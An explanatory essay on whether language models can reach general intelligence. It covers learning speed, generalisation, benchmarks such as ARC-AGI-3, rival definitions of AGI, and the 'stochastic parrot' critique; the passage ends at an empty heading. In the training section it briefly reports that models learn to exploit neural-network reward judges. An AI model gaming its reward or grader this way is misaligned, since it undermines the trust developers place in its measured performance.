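# Why language models may fall short of general intelligence: learning speed, generalisation and the "stochastic parrot" critique

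## How do language models learn, and what do critics say is missing?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Many of their developers expect extending this approach to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means a machine that can learn and do the range of intellectual work that people do. Some researchers and commentators think it will not, and most of their objections concern how these models learn.

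### Training, stage by stage

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on a set of adjustable numbers, the weights. A large model has billions of them. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the output improves by some measure. In pretraining, the longest stage, the measure is how well the network predicts text that already exists. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, writes the quantity that training minimises, the loss, as a sum over all the training texts. For a single text it comes to one line:

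L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. Take the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a half-trained model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Text so far | Actual next word | Probability p | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | capital | 0.01 | 4.61 |
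| The capital | of | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| The capital of | France | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The capital of France | is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The capital of France is | Paris | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The loss for the sentence is the sum of the last column, about 9.03. For every weight, an algorithm works out which direction of change would lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step that way. At the last word, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8, so the step raises its score in proportion to the remaining 0.2. The step also lowers the scores of "Lyon", "large" and every other candidate in proportion to the probability each received. If "Paris" had started with a probability of 0.2, the increase would have been four times as strong.

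The loss formula contains only tokens and probabilities. If the training text had contained "Lyon" instead of "Paris", the same arithmetic would have raised the probability of "Lyon". But a network that reliably gives "Paris" a high probability, however someone phrases the sentence, must have stored something about France, and the loss doesn't limit what the network can store to predict well. Much of the dispute about understanding depends on which of these two facts writers give more weight.

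Companies rarely publish the full details of their training. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage. The larger version, with 32 billion weights, was first trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web text, academic papers and similar material. It was then trained on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and general knowledge, and on another 100 billion to train it to handle long documents. These stages took about 47 of the 56 days of training, mostly on 1,024 processors. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, since lists of questions also occur in the training data.

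Instruction training teaches a language model to answer prompts. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the usual first step, which is further training on curated pairs of prompts and good responses. Learning from human preferences typically follows. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes how people rank several responses to the same prompt, a separate network learns to predict the rankings, and training then adjusts the language model's weights to favour responses that the separate network scores highly. A newer method drops the separate network and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons.

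The last stage is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, on problems whose answers a program can check. It is commonly called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a well-known account. The model receives a mathematics problem, for example, writes out its working and puts its final answer in a box. One rule checks whether the answer is right and another checks the format, and the two rewards count equally. Training then adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to judge these problems because it had observed that models learn to exploit such judges. During training, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to go back over its first approach to a problem. A reasoning model is one that has had this training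 and writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

The procedure is inefficient in one way that is relevant to the critics' case. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, explained in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that the model may take many thousands of steps before it proposes a solution. It learns nothing until that solution is graded, and the single grade then serves as the training signal for every step.

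In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, which are scored on whether the answer is correct rather than on how closely it matches human text. The common description "trained only to predict the next word" therefore fits a base model but not a reasoning model, even though both still produce one token at a time. How much the extra stage teaches is less settled. Ettinger and colleagues point out that researchers usually study it on models whose developers have not disclosed the pretraining data. If that data includes the test questions, spurious rewards can raise scores as much as true ones. In that case, the reward is probably drawing out something the base model already had rather than teaching the skill.

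### Where learning can happen

Once a company releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed, however many conversations it has. That leaves two other places where a deployed system can learn something.

The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time, including its own earlier output. If the window contains instructions, worked examples or corrections, the model can often do a task that it could not do without them, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes drafting an essay with a model, passage by passage. The model's first few suggestions are bad, but after he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph are good. The model loses what it has learned this way when the session ends.

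How much a model can learn this way depends on what stays in the context window. In July 2026 OpenAI reported a test on small puzzle games that come without instructions (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*). Its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it, the same model, with unchanged weights, scored 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but the improvement is plausible enough, because under the official software the model had to work out the game afresh at each turn.

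The remaining place to keep information is outside the model, in notes, files and programs that the system writes and can reopen later. These survive when the context window fills up or the session ends, but they help only if the right part is loaded back into the window. Patel doubts that written notes can convey much skill. He compares the arrangement to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written advice. He also reports that a coding assistant undid an optimisation he had made with it, because the summary of their session left out the reason for the change.

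A company can collect records of use and train its next model on them. The essay *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that this falls short of what people do. It says that retraining improves a model's general picture of how the world works, but the model's understanding of the particular situation still exists only in the context, whereas people continually turn their understanding of particular situations into general understanding. Some systems do change their weights while in use. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) says that the breakthrough in the foundation's 2024 puzzle competition was test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights on the task it is trying to solve. Commercial chatbots do not ordinarily work this way.

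### Model or system?

When people argue about "the model", they may mean a base model, a reasoning model, or a full system in which software called a harness gives a model its observations, carries out its actions and manages its memory.

On the ARC Prize Foundation's first benchmark, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that require inferring a new rule from a few examples, base models still did poorly in March 2026, while reasoning models had improved dramatically. Harnesses can matter as much as the type of model. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built while looking at other games. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that the harness supplied a strategy that happened to suit some games, and it keeps such results off its official leaderboard.

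GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how easily people confuse the levels. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% on the less public part of the benchmark with a plain harness that lets a model carry forward only its own visible notes, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's tools for preserving hidden reasoning and condensing long sessions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the 99.9% as the model's score. Many outlets then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the plain harness. TNW corrected the comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and admitted that its own coverage had printed it without the caveat.

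Critics make the opposite mistake when they describe how a base model is trained and draw conclusions about a reasoning model with a file system. The boundary between a model and the system around it also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a wrapper around GPT-3 and that OpenAI later trained it into o1. The term "base model" is also less precise than it sounds, since the middle stage of Olmo 3's training deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning.

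### The four claims

The critics' case comes down to four claims about what is missing:

- Slow learning: language models need far more data or practice than a person does to reach the same level of skill.
- Weak generalisation: their skill falls away quickly when a task departs from what they trained on.
- No lasting learning: after deployment they do not turn experience into durable knowledge or skill.
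- No understanding: they arrange words by probability without grasping what the words mean, which is the thought behind the phrase "stochastic parrot", coined by Bender and colleagues in 2021.

These claims are logically separate. A person with severe amnesia may follow an argument, pick up the rules of a card game and explain a joke, but remember none of it the next morning. Such a person fails only at lasting learning. A machine that keeps what it learns and applies it widely, but needs ten thousand repetitions where a child needs ten, fails only on speed. Another machine might master each new job from a few examples and retain it for good, but cope badly with any variation on the job. Its fault is weak generalisation, although some people would also deny that it understands its jobs. Weak generalisation and lack of understanding are the hardest claims to separate. Whether a machine could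 fail on understanding alone depends on what the word means. If understanding is whatever lets one cope with new cases, then a machine that copes has it. If it requires a link between words and the things they stand for, a machine could learn fast, generalise and remember, and still lack it.

Critics treat these objections as separate, and some accept one while rejecting another. The essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists data efficiency, generalisation and continual learning (its term for lasting learning) as separate items. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* holds that language models are much worse at unfamiliar problems than people who are equally good in the areas the models trained on, but rejects the idea that they are "just parrots". Patel thinks that the lack of lasting learning is a huge problem, but also that the reasoning models of mid-2025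 really reason.

Learning speed and robustness are logically independent, but they could still have a common cause. Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he suspects that people have some better principle of learning, which would explain both their speed and their robustness. He may be right, but he declined to describe the principle, so it can't be tested yet.

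The claim that language models learn slowly also needs to be more specific, because a system can learn slowly in training but quickly within a session. ARC Prize found that Astra, with OpenAI's memory tools, finished 96% of the levels in fewer moves than the median person who completed them. That is fast learning within a session, but it is not evidence that Astra's training was efficient or, since the weights did not change, that the learning lasted.

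### How much does a failure prove?

A failed test can support conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is that the tested model fails, which soon goes out of date as new models appear. In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, but six months later Astra reached 62.7%, even with the plain harness. A conclusion limited to the models available in March would still be correct.

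The claim that a training method fails is stronger, and needs evidence that the failure persists as models grow, and preferably an explanation of why. The history of the ARC puzzles is a fairly good example. Critics who said that pretraining on ever more text did not solve the first set were right. Reasoning models, which are language models with a further stage of training and more computation when answering, then made rapid progress on it. Anyone who had concluded that no language model could do the puzzles would have been wrong.

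Several prominent critics make only this middle-strength claim. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. But Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he considers the tendency of networks to lose old knowledge when they learn new things "totally curable", and he has co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning. He objects to how people train language models, but not to neural networks themselves. Sutskever likewise takes human learning as proof that better learning is possible, though he cautions that human neurons may do more computing than we think.

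"Nothing of this kind can succeed" is a different sort of claim. No number of failed tests can establish it, because the next system may pass. It requires an argument based on something all the systems in question share, such as the training objective, the architecture or the lack of a body. It must also specify which systems count as "this kind". An argument about networks that learn only from the next-token loss may be sound but not apply to a model that has also been trained with reinforcement learning, keeps notes and can run code.

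## What counts as general intelligence, and are language models too specialised for it?

Whether language models fall short of general intelligence depends on what they can do and on how the term is defined. Published definitions range from ones that today's models already meet to ones that even people don't meet.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) write that most definitions of general intelligence differ on two questions. The first is whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is whether the tasks that count are all tasks, those people can do, or only the important ones.

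### Doing tasks and learning to do them

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the widest definition in 2007, writing that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula adds up the reward an agent can expect in every environment that a computer program could describe, giving more weight to simpler environments. The score has no pass mark, and nobody can calculate it exactly. Legg and Hutter said that practical problems prevented the definition from being a usable test. For present models, it implies only that skill with text is a small part of the total, and that a model which writes good essays but does badly at an unfamiliar game scores lower for it.

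Goldfeder and colleagues call this definition infeasible. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning method works best on every problem, and argue that a system with finite resources can't be strong across all computable environments. This is a good objection to requiring excellence in every environment, but it has less force against a weighted total. The theorem treats all problems as equally likely, whereas Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, so a method that looks for simple regularities can do better overall than one that doesn't.

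François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, proposed in 2019 to measure learning instead of skill, because a developer can produce skill at almost any one game by building in knowledge of it or supplying enough practice. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. His formula takes the skill a system reaches on each task and weights it more heavily the less the task resembles anything the system has met. It then divides by what the system started with (its priors) and what it practised on (its experience). If two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and learn to play chess equally well, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure.

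*ARC-AGI-3* accordingly defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". By this definition, a high exam mark is weak evidence of general intelligence until we know what went into the training, which for a language model is usually trillions of tokens. The foundation's own games test only part of the idea, because their score counts the moves a player makes in a new game but not the reasoning between moves or what the player learned beforehand. A model could match people on that score and still do badly on Chollet's full formula. It is hard to say how badly, because people also start with priors from evolution and years of childhood experience, and there is no agreed way to measure those in the same units as a model's training data.

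### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to score the general intelligence of current models. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores rise and fall together. The paper derives ten broad abilities from the theory and scores models out of ten on each, using tests adapted from the kinds psychologists use on people.

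| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score roughly doubled between the two models, with a striking gain in reasoning. The three reasoning points GPT-5 still missed were for induction and for a task that requires working out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback of "right" or "wrong". GPT-6 Astra's later success at unfamiliar games suggests that newer models have narrowed this gap.

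The score for memory storage did not change. The example questions cover ordinary tasks, such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier that day or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the deficit to amnesia and call it perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They also argue that developers hide it with "capability contortions", such as loading an entire codebase into the context window because the model can't remember it from one day to the next. Search tools similarly hide unreliable recall of facts. They say these workarounds are costly and fail on work that builds up over days or weeks.

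Whether a workaround should count is partly a choice. A system that writes the address in a file can answer the question about it by reopening the file. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological theory leaves the evaluator to decide which memory aids to allow and how to weight and combine the abilities. But the blogger chrhenning notes in *Continual Learning* that storing an experience is different from learning from it. A model could look up everything that happened last week and be no better at its job, so even a score of ten out of ten for memory storage might not answer the critics' complaint about lasting learning.

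The single total is also questionable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, but they add the ten scores, which lets a strong part make up for a weak one. If they multiplied the scores instead, GPT-5 would get zero. They concede that a system with no memory storage could reach 90% despite this severe handicap, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. That seems right, because the profile contains most of the information. "57% of the way to AGI" is a poor summary of it, since nothing suggests that the remaining points will be as easy to gain as the earlier ones.

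Their test also deliberately leaves out physical skills, to measure the mind and not "its actuators or sensors". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but includes physical skills. Its measure of generality gives equal weight to the average cognitive score and the sensorimotor score, so a machine with full marks on every cognitive test but no ability to sense or move would get half the maximum score.

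### The exchange in *Nature*

On 2 February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all of the University of California, San Diego, arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. Vannacci's *Intelligenza umana e LLM* gives its title as "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear".

They start from how we judge whether other people understand something, which is by accumulating evidence from conversation and problem-solving rather than by looking inside their heads. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes a passage that describes general intelligence as a matter of "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability across domains such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance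 within them. What counts as sufficient is settled by clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not.

In the university's account of the comment, Erika Johnson sets out three tiers of evidence for general intelligence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and his colleagues say that the leading models meet the first two, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They add that general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either.

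*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, is a longer version of the reply they wrote for *Nature*. (Marcus also co-authored the Hendrycks definition.) They accuse Chen and his colleagues of mistaking ever better statistical approximation for intelligence, and of changing what AGI has historically meant. They say the term meant flexible competence that holds up in new situations, which test scores alone were never enough to establish.

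In their reply, Marcus and his co-authors accept that language models have strong benchmark results, are fluent across domains and have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. The factual dispute is about how models perform outside the tests. Marcus and his co-authors say that developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks or close imitations of them, and that performance then drops in real settings that differ only modestly. They cite medical studies in which models still answered correctly when key inputs were missing, which suggests that the answers did not depend on those inputs. The models then became unstable when the questions changed slightly. This is their best evidence because it directly concerns what Chen's "depth" is supposed to mean.

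Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. But how fast firms benefit from a technology also depends on cost, regulation and habit. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom they cite with approval, leave economic value out of their definition for a similar reason, since the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent. Some of the reply's evidence on jobs also dates from 2023, well before reasoning models.

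The rest of the dispute is mostly about what "general intelligence" means. One disagreement is over whether the inner process matters if the behaviour is good enough. Marcus and his co-authors recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even ones they had never seen, yet nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason abstractly. The philosopher Tim Maudlin goes further in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* He says that a big enough table of stored replies could pass any typed test and still have no intelligence at all. He accepts that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but says this doesn't matter to the conceptual point.

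Maudlin is right that good answers do not logically guarantee intelligence, but they can still be strong evidence of it. Nobody can build the table, so a machine that gives good answers to new questions must be producing them in some other way. The pigeons had learned only one discrimination. Chen and his colleagues base their argument on breadth, and competence across very different tasks is harder to dismiss than a single trained skill.

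They disagree with Chollet about learning speed in the same way. A chess master who took ten years to reach mastery, they write, is "just as good a chess player" as one who took one year. That's true, but Chollet would ask which of the two would learn a new game faster, and their equal skill at chess doesn't make that question irrelevant. People can agree on every fact about the two players and still disagree about which is more intelligent, if some use "intelligence" to mean present ability and others use it to mean the ability to learn new skills.

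Chen and his colleagues are less consistent about whether general intelligence requires a body. They begin from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. But when critics object that models can't act in the physical world, Chen and his colleagues call this requirement anthropocentric and cite Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, replies that the definition was anthropocentric from the start, and that controlling movement is among the things human minds do. Will Conner adds that people who think a body matters usually mean that an intelligent system must respond to feedback from its surroundings. Hawking did that all his life, so his example shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not that it can develop without interacting with the world.

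### Is the skill tied to the training?

*ARC-AGI-3* gives a more specific reason to think that language models are too specialised. It says that reasoning models can automate work in any domain where the base model already knows enough and there is an exact way to check answers. It infers that the models' reasoning is tied to what they know. Models no longer need to have trained on the task itself, the paper says, but they depend on having trained on task-specific chains of reasoning.

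Both conditions are plausible given how reinforcement learning works. It strengthens attempts that earn a reward, so the model must know enough about the subject to reach a right answer now and then. Reinforcement learning also needs a grader that the model can't fool. Mathematics and programming have good graders, but there is nothing comparable for an essay on the causes of a war, and DeepSeek found that using a neural network as the grader is risky.

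If the argument is correct, a company that wants a model to be good at a new kind of work must gather the knowledge, build a checker and pay for the training each time. The paper predicts that automation will arrive first where the data exist and the returns are good. Success in fifty domains would then show that companies had prepared models for those domains, but it would be weak evidence about how models would do in another, especially in a field that nobody has invented yet.

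The paper contrasts this with human reasoning, which it describes as "not bound by domain knowledge". That is too strong as stated, since a good lawyer can't diagnose kidney disease without learning some medicine. But people can start with very little and pick up what they need, as members of the public did when they finished the foundation's games without instructions or practice. Even so, a game qualified for the benchmark if two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. More than two people finished many of the games, but the standard does not require most people to cope with each new problem.

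If the argument is right, reasoning skill won't carry over to domains that fail either condition. ARC-AGI-3 is the nearest thing to a test of this in 2026. Its games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and the designers tried to avoid any likeness to existing games, so background knowledge should help little. GPT-6 Astra's success, even with a plain harness, is hard to reconcile with the view that models can reason only about subjects they know well. But a game with a win condition is easy to check, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could train models on large numbers of artificial lookalikes. Without knowing what Astra trained on, outsiders can't tell how much of its score reflects transfer.

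Tasks with no exact way to check the answer are the harder case. Chen and his colleagues list competent creative and practical reasoning among the things models already do, which, if true, counts against the argument. A study that Marcus and his co-authors cite points the other way. People and models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while models tended to answer confidently. Models are trained on a great deal of text about newspapers, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference. A lack of practice at tasks with no exact answer is a likelier explanation, although the study dates from 2025 and was not designed to test this.

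Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme and so knows the models well but also has a stake in them, takes a middle position. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he said in 2026 that today's models are strong at code and mathematics and that their reasoning keeps getting more general, but that they still cannot learn from experience.

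A direct test would be to train one of two copies of a base model with reinforcement learning in mathematics alone, then compare both copies on work that no program can grade. None of the evidence above comes from such a test. For now, the strong version of the argument, that skill stays within the domains a model was trained on, looks doubtful. A weaker version seems likely, that models are at their best where a program can check the answer and less dependable elsewhere. This version reflects how companies trained models in early 2026. A trustworthy way of grading open-ended work would remove one of the two conditions it depends on.

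### Are people general?

Calling models too specialised assumes that people are not. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a co-author of Goldfeder's paper, rejects the assumption. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he has dismissed the concept itself and called human generality an illusion.

His favourite example is chess, which he says people play badly because they don't have the memory to search through the tree of possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues add that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, loses to software that is not especially hard to write. We call him good at chess because we compare him with other people. Evolution shaped us for walking, seeing and planning in a physical world, so those feel easy and we forget how difficult they are, while chess feels like the height of intellect. On this view, we seem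 general to ourselves only because we can't perceive our blind spots.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argues that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He says the same of AI foundation models, the large models that underlie today's chatbots. He also finds it remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

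Hassabis's appeal to unlimited time and memory does little to support his case. A program that tried every possible rule in turn would also learn anything computable eventually, and no one would call it intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues reply similarly that with finite memory, time and attention, people handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". But Hassabis's point about invention is good. No hunter-gatherer gained anything from a talent for aircraft design, so whatever evolution gave us reaches well beyond the tasks it selected for. The chess example shows that people are far from the best possible players, but it doesn't weaken this point, because they can still learn the game in an afternoon.

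Both men can be right if they are comparing human abilities with different sets of problems. Humans can solve only a tiny fraction of the problems that mathematics allows, but a very broad range of those that people or their machines are ever likely to face. Only the second comparison matters for judging language models, and Hassabis can defend human generality without claiming that current models share it. In January 2026 he said that they were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported. A few months later he thought that AGI was possible within five years.

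Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the term "general intelligence" with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, and can also take on useful tasks that people can't do. They judge it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. This is close to Chollet's view, and their only stated objection to his definition is that it calls human-like intelligence "general" when he admits that it is general only in a limited sense. They extend the range of tasks beyond human ones but leave "important" undefined.

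By this standard, slow adaptation would be a fault in a language model, but specialisation is not. The paper recommends self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its own data. Pretraining on text is self-supervised learning, so this recommendation doesn't rule out language models. LeCun's case against them also depends on the claim that text is the wrong thing to predict. He wants machines to build their picture of the world "from sensory input" such as video, as he put it in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, and he doubts that turning the world into tokens will ever be enough.

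## What does the "stochastic parrot" critique say about understanding?

LeCun doubts that text is the right thing for machines to learn from. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) had already made the more radical claim that no amount of text can teach a machine what words mean. The paper grew out of a 2018 Twitter dispute and, as *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts, won a prize at the conference that published it. In 2021, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and three co-authors based the phrase "stochastic parrot" on its argument.

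### Form, meaning and an octopus

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning, as they define it, is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

E contains expressions, and I contains communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. Each pair (e, i) matches an expression with an intent it can convey, and understanding e means working out i. Things outside language can be non-physical, such as a bank account or a world that exists only in the speaker's mind.

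An expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same wherever people use it, but a listener needs more than this to work out what a speaker means. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) gives the example of someone who is deciding whether to take an umbrella and asks a friend if it is raining. The friend says yes. The person concludes that the friend recommends taking the umbrella, but the friend denies having said so. Anyone who knows English can understand from the "yes" that it is raining, but whether the friend was also giving advice depends on what the friend intended.

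Bender and Koller use a thought experiment to argue that a learner needs more than form. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by undersea telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It is extremely intelligent and very good at spotting statistical patterns, but it knows no English and never sees the islands. After long practice it can predict B's replies, so it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well. When A explains how to build a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that way to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what objects her words refer to.

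The argument has six steps:

1. Meaning relates an expression to something outside language, and to understand an expression is to recover what the speaker intends by it.
2. O receives only form.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to work out the relation, however much of it a learner receives.
4. So O does not learn what the messages mean.
5. Some conversations, such as the one about the bear, call for replies that connect words to real things.
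6. So O will eventually give itself away, and a sensitive enough test would expose any machine that learned in the same way.

Steps 1 to 4 are about understanding, while steps 5 and 6 are a prediction about behaviour. Someone could accept that O understands nothing and still doubt the prediction.

The argument is also narrower than many people who cite it assume. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text, now called a base model. They say their argument does not apply to a system also trained on, for example, reading-comprehension tests, because those tests contain information about how pieces of text relate in meaning. Such a system might learn some aspects of meaning. Developers train commercial chatbots on curated answers, human rankings and graded solutions, so on a natural reading the argument does not apply to them either.

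### Does text carry enough information?

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Bender and Koller support with two further thought experiments. In the first, a model trains on all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but never sees any program's inputs or outputs, and is then asked to run a program. In the second, a model trains on English text and a separate set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that these tests seem ridiculous and say that this is the point, because the tasks are impossible only because of what the training data leave out.

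Bender (2023), in *ChatGP-why*, adds a version for human learners. She asks whether you could learn Thai alone in the National Library of Thailand, with unlimited time and food, if every document containing pictures or a language other than Thai had been removed. She thinks the only strategies that would work bring in outside knowledge, such as finding a translation of a book you already know well.

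The 2020 paper also cites research on children. Dutch children who watch German television don't learn German from it, and in one study babies learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart by listening to a person in the room but not by listening to a recording. These findings are good evidence about how children learn but weaker evidence about what text contains, since a system that reads trillions of words may find regularities that no child could.

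Unlike the books in the Thai library, real training text also includes translations, descriptions of pictures, and programs printed next to their results. Bender and Koller discuss one such case, the unit tests on GitHub, which state what a program should return for a given input. They concede that a learner might get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

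An appendix to Bender and Koller's 2020 paper "Climbing towards NLU" tests whether GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, could complete "Three plus five equals". Four of its five attempts gave wrong numbers (seven, six, ten and five), and the other gave no number. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". GPT-3, which OpenAI described the same year, was a counterexample. It was trained only to predict text, but it could add two-digit numbers when the prompt included a few worked examples. Its training text evidently contained enough sums for prediction alone to teach the skill.

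A defender could reply that GPT-3 learned which numeral to write but not what eight is. That may be true, but a defender who says this abandons the prediction in step 6, at least for simple arithmetic. The bear example is also out of date. One of GPT-2's suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store, whereas a current chatbot gives ordinary survival advice.

The octopus is at a slight disadvantage in this comparison because it had read mostly small talk, while language models have read survival guides. But Bender and Koller insist that the amount of text makes no difference, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. They overlook the possibility that a learner finds rules, as people do when they learn one method of addition that works for every sum. Some experiments on language models' internal representations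 suggest that the models do find such rules.

### The 2021 paper

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) mostly discuss the harms of making language models ever larger. They cite an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They argue that text from the web overrepresents the views of people who already have power, and that developers collect more of it than anyone can document. They also worry that fluent mistakes will mislead readers, who assume that someone meant what they read. They give the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

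In a single sentence defining "stochastic parrot", Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". They support the claim about meaning with the 2020 argument and with experiments on early models such as Google's BERT. BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of following arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added altered questions so that certain words no longer gave away the answer. This was solid evidence about BERT, but it has limited bearing on models built years later.

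The paper also says that generated text is not grounded in "any model of the world", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That reason supports only the narrower claim that the model has had no practice at conveying thoughts. A description of the training data can't show whether a network has built a model of some part of the world, because that depends on what training stored in its weights.

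Bender and colleagues are more convincing when they say that coherence is in the eye of the beholder. People read intentions into fluent text, as A did when she accepted O's compliment about the catapult, so fluency is poor evidence of understanding. But charitable reading can't explain a model's success when its code runs correctly or its proof passes an automated check.

### What the authors have said since

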